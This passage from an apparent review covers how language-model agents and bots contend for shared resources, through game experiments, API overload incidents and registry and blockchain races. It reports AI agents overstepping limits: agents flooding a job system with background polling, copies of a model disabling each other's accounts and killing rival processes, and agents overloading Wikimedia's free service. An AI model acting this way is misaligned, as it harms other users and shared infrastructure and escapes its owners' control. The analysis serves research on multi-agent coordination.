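At each of levels 3 to 5, agents played 20 runs of 500 rounds at every capacity. When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the random agents of level 1 caused the fewest overloads and those of level 2 the most. Above that point, agents at levels 4 and 5 caused the fewest, close to none. The ranking still changed near one half in tests with 11 and 15 agents.

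Johnson traces this to the size of the groups. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner. A group of three that attempts together fits within a capacity of 4 but overloads a capacity of 2. Groups still helped at a capacity of 2, where level 5 had about 12 percentage points less overload than level 4, because without groups more agents could act together.

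With a capacity of 1, the agents at level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet those that followed their forecasts won 84 percent of the time. Johnson describes these followers as profiting from the collective failure, but they gained only points. Only 8.5 percent of rounds were free of overload, so at least 75 of every 84 wins came from holding back during an overload and receiving nothing. The followers presumably stayed away because their models forecast high demand, while the agents with the opposite disposition attempted, and two attempts are enough to overload a capacity of 1. Together, the seven agents were served at most 8.5 times in a hundred rounds, while the random agents of level 1 were served about 40 times.

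The overload rate alone is also a poor measure when capacity is plentiful. With a capacity of 6, level 1 agents attempt at random with probability 6/7 and overload the resource in 34 percent of rounds. Level 5 agents almost never overload it, but only three or four of them attempt in a typical round. If an overload destroys every request, the two levels get about the same number served, since level 1 averages 3.6 per round. If the server refuses only the excess, as most rate limiters do, level 1 averages 5.7, well above level 5.

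Johnson's results are weak evidence of how a modern agent would choose, because the models were never given the capacity or a goal, and separate code handled the learning and the grouping. The experiment is in effect a simulation that uses language models' forecasts.

### Copies of one model

More recent models have played the closely related minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. With 11 players, this is Mori and Johnson's game with a capacity of 5 and neutral names for attempting and holding back.

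Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, filled the 11 places with different mixtures of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the winning sides of the last three rounds and its own choices. Agents scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, counted over the second half of each 100-round game.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, out of 11 | Average score of Pro | Average score of Flash-Lite |
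|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Average scores are always negative because the winners are in the minority. Eleven players who choose by coin toss average −0.25, and the best possible average is −0.09. A population of Flash-Lite agents did about as well as players choosing by coin toss, and a population of the stronger model did worse.

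The likely cause is a shared habit. Given the same recent history, a Pro agent chose its favoured side about 74 percent of the time, compared with only about 54 percent for the Flash-Lite agents. Six agents with the same strong habit usually form the majority and lose, whereas a single agent with such a habit has little effect on the outcome.

Chong and colleagues worked out in advance where the advantage should disappear. If the Flash-Lite agents lean one way with probability 1/2 + ε and the Pro agents lean the other way with probability *q*, the two pulls balance when the Pro agents' share of the population is

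2ε/(2ε + 2*q* − 1).

The measured values of 0.039 and 0.737 predict that share to be 14 percent, although with so little data it could be anywhere from 7 to 25 percent. In the games, the advantage vanished at about 13 percent. Beyond that point, agents that divided themselves between the two sides could have kept an advantage. When there were six Pro agents, they finished 0.33 points per round behind the Flash-Lite agents. Perfect division would have put them 0.36 ahead, and sticking to the habit would have put them 0.30 behind.

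The experiment was a small pilot with one pair of models, one prompt and at most three games per mixture. Chong and colleagues also can't tell whether the Pro agents were predicting what the other agents would do or just following the same arbitrary rule, because six agents that share any rule would lose.

To break the habit, they then gave every agent a private random number in each round, which it could use as it liked. The correlation among Pro agents fell in two of the three mixtures where it could be measured, but the Pro agents' advantage did not return. Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88 percent of their explanations, yet their choices matched the obvious rule (one side for numbers below one half, the other side for the rest) only 52 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for Pro agents and 50 percent expected by chance. Mori and Johnson similarly found that reversing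 some final choices in code kept decisions more random than relying only on the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its text is. For an agent that has to retry at a random time, these results suggest leaving the random draw to the client program.

The same weakness appears even when agents have no history to misread. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and a group of people to name something from an open category, such as a letter or a city. When they rewarded pairs for giving different answers, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two people. When they rewarded matching answers, the copies matched 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent.

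If ten copies of a model chose retry times in this way, about 12 of the 45 possible pairs would pick the same time, compared with about two pairs among ten people. The models often wrote, correctly, that they should pick something obscure, but still picked the same obscure thing as each other. They were better at avoiding matches when Ballestero and colleagues had them write out a long list and choose from it at random, when the temperature was higher, or when the partner was a different model. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself made little difference.

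Some newer models can avoid one another in a simpler setting. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves without communicating. Scores range from −1 (the worst joint outcome) through 0 (the worst symmetric equilibrium) to 1 (the best joint outcome). One game rewards players for choosing different actions. Another is chicken, which has the same structure as the two-sender channel with a cost per attempt. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well. Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 in the first game, and most of these scored near 0 in chicken.

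Two identical players who choose independently between two actions will choose differently at most half the time, so the successful copies must have differed in some way. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no number to break the tie, but their procedure queries one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. A strong model could use that label to decide which copy takes which action, much as Cigler and Faltings' simpler learning agents used a shared signal to take turns. If so, numbering the agents might be enough to help capable models share an API.

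Larger groups were harder for the models. In congestion-avoidance games with four to six players and two actions, eight of the 11 downloadable models did worse than equilibrium play. With three actions, even the two best models did slightly worse than equilibrium play. Sinishaw and colleagues left GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the group games because of cost.

### When asking for more always pays

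Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a game where avoiding an expected crowd isn't an agent's best choice, unlike in the El Farol and minority games. Five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each round, every agent requests between 2 and 8 units, and more computing power means better work. If the requests total 20 units or less, each agent gets what it requested. If their total, *X*, is more than 20, each agent gets its request multiplied by (20/*X*)².

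Suppose each of five agents asks for 4 and gets 4. If one raises its request to 8, the requests total 24, and that agent gets 5.6 while the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2, but an agent that alone went back to 4 would get 1.2. Within the permitted range, an agent always gets more by asking for more, whatever the others do. An agent that cares only about its own work should therefore ask for 8.

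This makes the game a better match for selfish senders than El Farol, although overload does limited damage. An overloaded server hands out 400/*X* units, so it still delivers 10 units when all five agents ask for the maximum. Each agent then gets 2 units, the same as if all five had asked for the minimum.

Huang and colleagues compared three instructions. One told agents to prioritize the quality of their own work over avoiding overload, another reversed that order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. They ran each version three times, with five rounds per run, and agents received a report on allocations and cuts after every round.

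The server worked more efficiently when the instructions ranked avoiding overload first or did not rank the goals. But none of the three instructions eliminated overload. Some agents kept refusing to reduce their requests, which Huang and colleagues interpret as relying on others to reduce theirs. They conclude that such systems may need hard limits, because better prompts were not enough.

The experiment shows that agents can overload a server even when their instructions make avoiding overload the top priority. All three instructions included that goal, so the experiment did not test purely selfish agents.

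### Agents that cooperate

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report the opposite tendency. Their agents, all running Gemini Pro, bid for network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. In the two-player example, the whole capacity is worth 2 to each agent. At the equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but each agent's profit rises to 0.9.

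When Yao and colleagues told the agents to maximize their profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the equilibrium. When prompted to cooperate over ten rounds, they lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint outcome. However, the researchers had explained in that prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone, and had told the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids, and punish high ones. The agents were therefore following a strategy they had been given rather than discovering one.

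The cooperation also has little to do with congestion, because the network allocates all of its capacity regardless of the bids. If two identical agents both bid less, they save money but don't free any capacity for others.

Yao and colleagues' second game is closer to a crowded channel. Two agents choose quantities, and each agent's extra output lowers the other's profit. With the values they used, selfish agents each produce 5 units and earn a combined profit of 50. The best joint plan is 3.75 units each, for a combined profit of 56.25. One agent cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed a round later, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the experimenters made one player raise its output, the agent retaliated in the same round, then stopped retaliating once the player had cut back. Cooperation weakened again near the end, when few rounds remained in which to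 benefit from it.

In games with more than two players, the agents cooperated when they could observe each player's action but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own profit. Agents that share an API quota usually see only the total too, because the rate-limit headers show only how much of the account's allowance remains.

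Agents can also coordinate by talking. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar counted as crowded once 12 of them were inside. The agents had no task or score. They could message others nearby, and those inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable.

In all ten runs, attendance climbed to the limit and settled slightly above it, though agents did respond to crowding. Agents inside the bar stayed where they were 76.5 percent of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4 percent when it was crowded. For agents outside, the share rose from 39 percent to 81.2 percent when the bar was crowded. One agent left to make room for others and told them so. The agents had nothing to gain or lose, so these results are evidence of their social habits and only weak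 evidence about selfish contention.

In the Wi-Fi experiments, the agents work towards a common goal. In *Learning Multi-Access Point Coordination in Agentic AI Wi-Fi with Large Language Models* (2025), each access point is a language-model agent. One agent wins the channel through ordinary CSMA/CA, and the agents then negotiate over several rounds about who will use which slots. They can choose separate slots to avoid interference, or transmit together where the signals allow it. In a similar case study in *Large Language Models for Wireless Communications* (2025), the agents collide several times before they learn to share the slots.

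The negotiating access points try to maximize the throughput of the whole network, so, like the devices in cooperative ALOHA, they have no reason to cheat. An access point that tried to maximize only its own users' throughput might promise to stay out of a slot and then transmit in it.

### Waiting at a cost

None of these experiments rewards an agent for having fresh information. The nearest substitute is a warehouse test by Huang and colleagues, in which an idle agent loses 0.1 points per second and each completed operation earns 10 points. One agent picks items from shelves and a faster one packs them. Only one agent can work at each stage at a time. The packer often runs out of items, and can then either wait or start picking, which is not its job.

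Agents running GPT-4o mini waited in all ten runs, and one packer's score fell to −18.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer took over picking in nine of ten runs, sometimes from the start. The rising penalty for waiting thus led the more capable model to do the other agent's job. This extra work can even help in the warehouse, where nothing collides, but on a shared channel an agent that acts instead of waiting could destroy a rival's message.

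An experimenter could test the theory of freshness directly by subtracting each agent's age from its score in every round and varying how long collisions last. The theory predicts that selfish agents will collide more often when collisions are short.

### People in the same games

People do not solve these games perfectly either. Mori and Johnson report that in experiments by Chmura and Pitz, human players in congestion games swung back and forth, often reached extremes and rarely settled at an equilibrium. Johnson also cites an experiment by Leady in which people imitated one another and became more alike but, unlike the level 5 agents, did not split into opposed groups.

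*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. In most types of game, the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. An exception was Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. If the game repeats, the players can take turns getting the option they prefer. Mori and Johnson report that GPT-4 failed to keep up even simple turn-taking in experiments by Akata and colleagues.

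The review found no published comparison of people and language models in contests where everyone pays to try, win or lose. Yao and colleagues' bidding game is such a contest, but it had no human players. A channel with a cost for each attempt works the same way, so it remains unknown whether people or language models would hold back more there.

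## Reports and load tests from fleets of AI agents

Agents that share a real API key can fail in ways that a game's payoff table leaves out. On April 15, 2026, Agyemang and colleagues simultaneously started 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write scripts that demonstrate security flaws. All 11 sent their requests through one network proxy with one API key. Eight finished, two failed when their connections broke, and one failed after an HTTP 502 error, which means an intermediary got no valid response from the server behind it. The three that failed had each used about 45,000 tokens, so they wasted about 135,000 in total.

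Agyemang and colleagues write that all 11 agents would have succeeded if they had started 5 seconds apart, because the API had enough capacity to serve them in sequence, but they don't report testing this. A 5-second gap would separate the agents' first requests, but each agent makes dozens, and the timing of the later ones depends on how long each answer takes.

Crowding at the API may not have caused the deaths, either. None of the three errors was a 429. A broken connection or a 502 can also come from an overloaded proxy or a brief fault at the provider.

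### A scheduler in front of the API

After the incident, Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind, a program that runs on the user's machine and passes on the requests of all the agents there. The agents need no changes. HiveMind has five main parts:

- Admission control limits the number of requests in progress, by default to five for Anthropic's API.
- A rate-limit tracker reads the headers in each response and pauses the agents when the allowance is nearly gone.
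- Backpressure raises the cap on requests in progress by half a request at a time while responses are quick, and halves it after an error or when responses slow down. If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, it blocks all traffic for ten seconds and then lets one request through as a test.
- A token budget gives each agent a maximum. The agent gets a warning at 85 percent, and at 100 percent HiveMind saves its state and stops it.
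- A priority queue puts urgent tasks first, then those likely to use the fewest tokens. It holds back any task that depends on an unfinished one.

HiveMind also retries failed requests for the agents. If the API returns a 429 or a 502, or a connection breaks, HiveMind waits and tries again, and the agent just gets its answer later.

To test this, Agyemang and colleagues wrote a mock server that imitates Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs, including their rate limits. Each simulated agent made a series of calls, one at a time, and failed at the first error it couldn't recover from.

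| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Calls that fail at random | Agents lost without HiveMind | Agents lost with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 10, with occasional slow responses | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11, modelled on the incident | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |

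The runs with HiveMind took longer because it spread the requests over several minutes. Without it, the runs ended quickly because most of the agents had failed.

### Why so many simulated agents died

The simulation was harsher than the incident it was modelled on. It killed eight of 11 agents, while the real incident killed three.

Part of the reason is that the random errors occur no matter how few agents there are. If 13 percent of calls fail and an agent stops at its first failure, an agent that needs ten calls has a 75 percent chance of not finishing, even when it is the only one using the server.

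In the runs without random errors, the rate limit caused the failures. Suppose ten agents each need six quick calls, and the server allows 50 per minute. If the agents progress at the same pace, the server answers five calls from each agent and refuses the sixth, so all ten fail and no task is completed. Five agents would need only 30 calls in total, so none would fail. This would explain why the table shows no losses with five agents but a total loss with ten.

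A limiter that refuses only the excess calls can therefore still make every agent's task fail, if a task needs many calls and one refusal ends it. But an agent would gain by waiting alone, so this isn't a collision trap. If one of the ten waited for a minute, the other nine would get 45 answers in their first five rounds and five more in the sixth, so five of them would finish. The agent that waited could then use the next minute's allowance and finish too.

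Agyemang and colleagues repeated the 11-agent scenario with parts of HiveMind switched off. No agent died when they removed only admission control or only the rate-limit tracker. One died when they removed backpressure, and seven died when they removed central retries. Nine died when they left only admission control on.

They conclude that retrying is the most important part. The test nearly guarantees this result, because scheduling can't undo a random error that kills an agent. The smaller differences mean little, because with every part switched on, HiveMind lost no agents in this experiment but lost two in the same scenario in the main results.

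The comparison also leaves out agents that retry for themselves, which Agyemang and colleagues argue would all come back at the same moment and hit the limit again. Real agent programs often retry. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on financial research, retries up to eight times after a 429, with growing and randomized waits. If the first wait is one second and each later wait is double the one before, eight retries cover more than four minutes, long enough to outlast a one-minute limit.

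Other developers coordinate their agents from the start. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025) treats reasoning among several language models as a game, but the models don't compete for the API. A shared job queue and token counter keep them within the provider's limits, and each call can be retried up to three times.

Agyemang and colleagues also ran ten agents, with three turns each, against two real servers that run a language model on the user's own computer. All ten finished on both servers, with or without HiveMind. These servers queue excess requests instead of refusing them, so running ten agents at once caused only a delay. On one server the agents took 30.5 seconds without HiveMind and 28.5 with it, and on the other they took 3.9 and 3.6. An earlier run had lost one agent to a dropped connection, a kind of error that HiveMind didn't yet retry.

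In all of these tests, the agents had one owner, and the simulated ones followed a fixed program. None of them chose to send a request at another's expense. Their failures came from poor coordination, which the owner could fix by installing a scheduler that no agent had any reason to evade.

### Scheduling real calls

In the experiment with real OpenAI calls described earlier, Yalcinkaya and colleagues compared sessions that retried independently with sessions that shared a queue. The independent sessions were refused more than five times for every call they completed, but still finished about as quickly as the queued ones when requests were the scarce resource. An agent can still finish its work despite repeated refusals if its program handles them.

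Independent retries did worse than a first-come, first-served queue when tokens were scarce. Sessions that started at regular intervals took an average of 897 seconds with retries and 826 with the queue. Sessions that started in clusters took 870 seconds with retries and 720 with the queue.

An agent that sends five calls in parallel can't continue until it has all five answers, so the best scheduler favored calls from sessions with fewer calls outstanding. It gives each call a priority of one divided by the number of calls its session has outstanding. Five parallel calls start at 0.2 each, and the last one left rises to 1. This reduced the average session time by 18 to 35 percent compared with the first-come, first-served queue.

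The slowest sessions improved much less than the average. When requests were scarce and starts were regular, the average completion time fell by 34 percent, but the time within which 95 percent of sessions finished fell only from 831 seconds to 828. When tokens were scarce and starts were clustered, that 95 percent time rose from 954 seconds to 1,000.

Those tests used artificially low limits. Yalcinkaya and colleagues then ran 200 sessions under their OpenAI account's actual limits of 5,000 requests and 2 million tokens per minute. When a session started every quarter of a second, few calls had to wait, and the priority scheduler was slower, at 99 seconds compared with 94. It was 9 percent faster when a session started every tenth of a second, and 15 percent faster when sessions started in clusters.

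In one attempted improvement, the scheduler sent a smaller call whenever the highest-priority call seemed too large for the remaining token allowance. With scarce tokens and regular starts, this raised the average time by 44 percent. The scheduler overestimated call sizes by about 31 percent, so it kept passing over large calls that would have fit, and often a whole session was waiting for one of them.

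The priority rule also depends on owners registering their sessions honestly. An owner could register each of five parallel calls as a separate session, and all five would then have the highest priority. Owners within one firm may have little reason to do that, but customers competing for a service would have a reason.

### Agents that set their own polling rate

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a more direct test of what agents choose, in which Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

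If each free place goes to whichever agent asks first, selfish agents would have good reason to ask this often, because the agent that asks most often gets the largest share, as with a shared token bucket. Once all of them ask 30 times per second, none has that advantage, and the system has to handle 30 times as many requests as if each asked once per second.

Anthropic instead attributes the flood to the tendency of copies of a model to make the same decision, which it says also causes other failures. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Similar agents would speed up together, but agents that think quite differently could also do so if they were competing for places. Running the experiment with a mixture of models, or with a charge for each request, would help separate the two explanations.

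Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it is also unclear whether the agents reduced the number that got through. If the system had room for only about 117, the agents wasted requests but didn't reduce the number of jobs accepted, as at an ordinary rate limiter. If it could have taken thousands, the polling probably used up the bandwidth, and the outcome was much closer to a collision trap.

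The agents' polling rate is weak evidence about how often agents would poll to monitor prices, stock levels or security alerts, because these agents were racing for places, not trying to stay up to date. If an agent polls at regular intervals and gets immediate answers, its information is on average half an interval old, which is 30 seconds when it polls once a minute and half a second when it polls once a second. Increasing the rate from once to 30 times per second would make the information less than half a second fresher on average and require 30 times as many requests. Few monitoring agents would need that unless they were also racing to act on the information.

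Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

In a second experiment, the agents could destroy one another's work, as senders on a channel can. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, on a machine all three could control. None knew about the others at first, and they soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the rival versions.

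How this ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, while most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. The truces came about because the agents could find out who the others were and leave them messages, but clients of a public API usually can't do either.

### Overloads at GitHub

GitHub, which stores code and runs automated jobs for software developers, has published unusually detailed accounts of its overloads. In an April update on its availability, GitHub (2026) says it began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 was designing for a thirtyfold increase, mainly because work done by agents was growing rapidly. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), the number of commits (saved sets of changes to code)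 then rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion in August. GitHub measured this growth directly, but it doesn't report what share of the commits agents made.

In one incident, the affected traffic clearly came from agents. GitHub's *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) describes a surge of requests on February 9 to the servers behind the company's programming agent. The surge exceeded an internal rate limit, and 154,000 users saw failed requests over about six hours. GitHub solved the problem by raising the limit, so the servers evidently could have handled more requests than the original limit allowed.

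A new feature caused a similar failure on May 19. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026), the feature sent more calls to a component that several services share, and the services' combined calls exceeded its limits. At the peak, about 13 percent of Copilot API requests failed, and about 24 percent of remote sessions could not start.

Backoff failed for a trivial reason in another incident that month, described in GitHub's availability report for May (GitHub, 2026). An attempt to start more virtual machines for running developers' jobs hit an internal rate limit. The software was supposed to back off, but the refusals carried a status code that didn't trigger the backoff. About 13.5 percent of jobs that needed a standard machine in the affected region failed, and about 8,500 code reviews by Copilot timed out.

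The August 17 outage included a full retry storm. Traffic reached a new peak, a component in one data center failed to scale up, and users could no longer log in reliably. About 20 percent of web and API requests failed. Slow replies then triggered a bug that made the code editor VS Code retry in a loop. According to the incident report from GitHub (2026), requests for Copilot access tokens (temporary passes that programs use to log in) rose from the normal 7,000–9,000 per second to 70,000–100,000.

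Engineers reduced the retries in GitHub's own systems and answered the token requests with status 403 ("forbidden"). They then let the traffic back in gradually. Most services had recovered after about three hours, but the token service took more than four hours longer. The incident resembles the metastable failures described earlier.

GitHub blames its failure to add capacity in time, and the retry bug was in an editor, where fixed code determined when to try again. Agents contributed mainly by adding traffic, so this was not a case of agents competing for an API. Other automated traffic also played a part. GitHub says that scraping attacks made the recovery harder, and it had attributed an overload of its search system in April to a likely botnet.

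GitHub's August availability report (2026) describes two more cases. On August 6, a routine software update briefly reduced capacity and overloaded the service that assigns jobs to machines. During the recovery, some machines got stuck retrying jobs that GitHub had already withdrawn. They could not take valid jobs while retrying, so the backlog grew. These useless retries consumed capacity, unlike refusals at an ordinary limiter.

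On August 26, a burst of events overloaded a database. GitHub had no automatic way to slow incoming work, so engineers slowed it by hand. At first, they let in slightly too much for the database to recover.

GitHub has since begun applying retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to requests between its own services, where it controls both sides. The August 17 storm came partly from software on customers' computers, where GitHub can release a corrected editor but can't control what other programs do.

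### Stale answers at Wikidata

Agents can also overload a service that belongs to someone else. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, runs a free service for searching Wikidata, its database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) summarizes the foundation's October 5 statement. Agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's servers and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata service. During a partial outage in May, half of the queries from outside timed out, and six servers answered from data more than 20 hours old.

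The link between the measured numbers of requests and timeouts is an inference. Wikimedia says only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to the outage, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) also reports.

A ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator (2026), the foundation's public site for tracking technical work, provides firmer evidence that automated traffic can cause this kind of failure. It describes an incident at the same service in which timeouts returned to normal once engineers blocked requests matching a scraper's signature. The engineers also took servers with outdated data out of use until their data was current.

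The ticket lists a change that would stop the service from throttling the program that brings in new data. This suggests that a limit meant to protect the service was also slowing its updates. If so, the overload harmed even users whose requests succeeded, because they received outdated data without any error.

The agents faced almost the same incentives as senders with free attempts, because the query service doesn't charge and the foundation paid for the load. There is no sign that the agents were competing with one another. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports the foundation's concern that agents can drain sites that already have few resources.

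Greig also reports that agents likely operated by OpenAI wrote notes about their tasks in Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. Anyone using the tool could have read them, much as Anthropic's agents could read one another's posts in a forum. Wikimedia found that the notes did not appear to lead to any coordination.

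## Observations of rival bots at domain registries and on blockchains

Most of the agents in those fleets had one owner or no reason to compete. In two older cases, bots with rival owners race to register expired domain names or to profit from price gaps on blockchains. In both, many bots send requests to one limited interface, and the first to succeed gets the domain or the profit. Most of these bots are ordinary software following fixed rules, so their behavior is evidence of what the incentives do but not of how language models reason.

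### The race for expired names

VeriSign (now Verisign) runs the registry, or master list, of .com domain names. Only registrars, firms accredited by the oversight body ICANN, can send it registration requests. When VeriSign deletes a name whose owner has stopped paying, the first registrar to request the name gets it.

In the summer of 2001, a few registrars began flooding the registry during the hours when it deleted names. ICANN's *Advisory* (2001) reports that VeriSign first responded by limiting each registrar to 250 simultaneous connections and 256K of bandwidth.

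The limits failed, and according to a notice that ICANN (2001) published on August 10, registrars were sending more than 400 million availability checks in six hours, or about 18,500 per second, to get a few hundred desirable names. Some held connections they weren't using, apparently to keep rivals out. Many other registrars found it difficult or impossible to do their normal business, although VeriSign said it could handle six times its typical peak load of transactions. VeriSign then stopped releasing names. The race therefore reduced useful work, and much of the harm fell on registrars that took no part in it.

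VeriSign's next plan, which ICANN (2001) published on August 23, gave each registrar 15 guaranteed connections for ordinary business. Three quarters of registrars had never used more than that. Bulk checks had to go through a separate pool, with at most 50 connections per registrar. A registrar that ran bulk checks in the ordinary pools would lose access to them for seven days after a third offence, and for 30 days after any later one. VeriSign also set a daily release time and told registrars they had no need to send bulk requests for more than 45 minutes around it.

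### Buying more identities

Registries limited the registration attempts each registrar could make, but one firm can own many registrars. Murphy (2016), in *DropCatch spends millions to buy FIVE HUNDRED more registrars*, links purchases of registrars directly to these limits.

In *Game of Registrars*, Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017) grouped registrars with similar names or the same contact details to measure how many accreditations individual firms held. DropCatch, a firm that specializes in catching names as the registry releases them, had 1,252, most of them for numbered companies. Its rival Pheenix had companies named after George Washington and Napoleon Bonaparte. Three such firms controlled 75 percent of all accredited registrars.

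In August 2016, more than 99.9 percent of attempts to create a .com name failed. Lauinger and colleagues attribute at least 80 percent of all attempts to failed drop-catching, the race to re-register names as they are deleted. Names re-registered on the day of their deletion made up at most 9.5 percent of new .com registrations. The sample registrars from Pheenix and DropCatch succeeded about once in 2,000 attempts, while the ordinary registrar Gandi succeeded 99.3 percent of the time. Gandi's success rate suggests that the volume of attempts no longer kept ordinary customers out, as it had in 2001.

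In *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds* (2018), Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues followed 4.6 million .com names that expired in early 2018. They found that Verisign deleted names in order of their last update, which let them estimate the earliest moment each one could be registered. About 9.5 percent of the deleted names were re-registered within the same second. DropCatch made 99.3 percent of its registrations that fast. The study records who registered each name, but not how many requests the unsuccessful competitors sent.

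By then the racers were paying much more of the cost themselves, though Verisign still had to process the failed requests. DropCatch's accreditations each cost more than $4,000 a year, which came to at least $13,700 a day in total, or about $5 for each .com name it sold. Its customers paid at least $59 for a name, compared with about $15 for an ordinary registration.

An annual fee limits the number of accreditations a firm will buy, but not how heavily it uses each one. Once the firm has paid, further requests cost it almost nothing until it reaches the registry's limit. Extra accreditations also don't increase the number of names available. If three equally good firms each went from 100 accreditations to 1,000, they would win the same shares, but their combined fees would rise from $1.2 million to $12 million a year.

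Pheenix's accreditations eventually earned less than they cost. In one week of early 2017, its 498 registrars caught 301 .com names, while SnapNames caught 7,623 with 466 registrars. At that rate, each Pheenix registrar would catch about 31 .com names a year. Even at $80 each, those names would bring in about $2,500, well below the annual accreditation fee. That November, Pheenix gave up 448 accreditations, which saved it at least $1.2 million in fixed fees, according to the trade news site Domain Incite.

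Other firms have kept buying accreditations. Murphy (2026), in *DropCatch acquires 300 more registrars*, counts more than 1,500 under the DropCatch brand, almost 47 percent of the world's 3,323. The owner of SnapNames and the Singaporean firm Gname each have over 500. Gname's latest 200 cost $700,000 in application fees and add $800,000 a year, according to Domain Incite's *Gname adds another 200 registrars*. The limits on each registrar did not end the race, but they shifted firms' spending toward accreditations.

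A registry could instead change how it chooses the winner. In March 2002, VeriSign asked ICANN for permission to try a waiting list, according to *Embittered Registrars Sue Embattled ICANN*. Some registrars also auction their customers' expired names before the registry deletes them. Lauinger and colleagues call these auctions technically efficient, because they cause no flood of requests. But a sale at that stage removes the 30-day period in which the former owner could still recover the name.

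The .uk registry penalized registrars for failed requests, which is closer to the charge per attempt that theorists recommend. Lauinger and colleagues mention this penalty but do not measure its effect.

### Speculative attempts on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared ledger that processes transactions in batches called blocks. Each transaction uses computing work, measured in units called gas, and its sender pays a fee for that work. When someone's trade leaves a token cheaper on one exchange than on another, a bot can buy it at the lower price and sell it at the higher one, which is called arbitrage. The first bot to do this takes the profit and closes the price gap.

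Many fast, low-fee blockchains keep waiting transactions private so that bots can't exploit a trade before it happens. But a bot that waits until the block is published will usually find that a rival has already closed any price gap. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) describes how bots get around this by sending transactions without knowing whether a gap exists. (MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from getting transactions into the right place in a block.) When such a transaction runs, it checks the prices, trades if it finds a gap, and otherwise stops.

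One bot on Base, a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, sent about 350 failed transactions for every success. Flashbots gives an example of a successful transaction that earned $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees. If that is typical, the bot makes money as long as each failure costs less than about 0.03 cents.

Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it looked up exchange prices at least four times and moved no tokens. On Base in February 2025, spam used about 56 percent of gas and paid 14 percent of fees. On OP Mainnet, a similar network, it used about 57 percent of gas and paid about 9 percent of fees.

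Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, explain the volume with a model in which bots keep adding attempts until another one would lose money. In a simple case, one trade opens a gap worth *r*, and each attempt to exploit it costs *c*. The block has room for everyone and runs the trade and the *n* attempts in random order. At least one attempt comes after the trade with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), so the bots together expect to earn *rn*/(*n* + 1) and spend *nc*. These amounts are equal when

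*n* = *r*/*c* − 1.

A gap worth $1 therefore attracts 9 attempts if each costs 10 cents, 99 if each costs 1 cent, and 999 if each costs a tenth of a cent. In every case the bots spend all they earn, as selfish senders do on a channel where attempts have a cost.

Competition may not eliminate real bots' profits. Flashbots found that two operators were behind more than 80 percent of the spam on Base, which suggests that newcomers can't easily compete those profits away. Wang and colleagues accept that bots with better technology may stay profitable.

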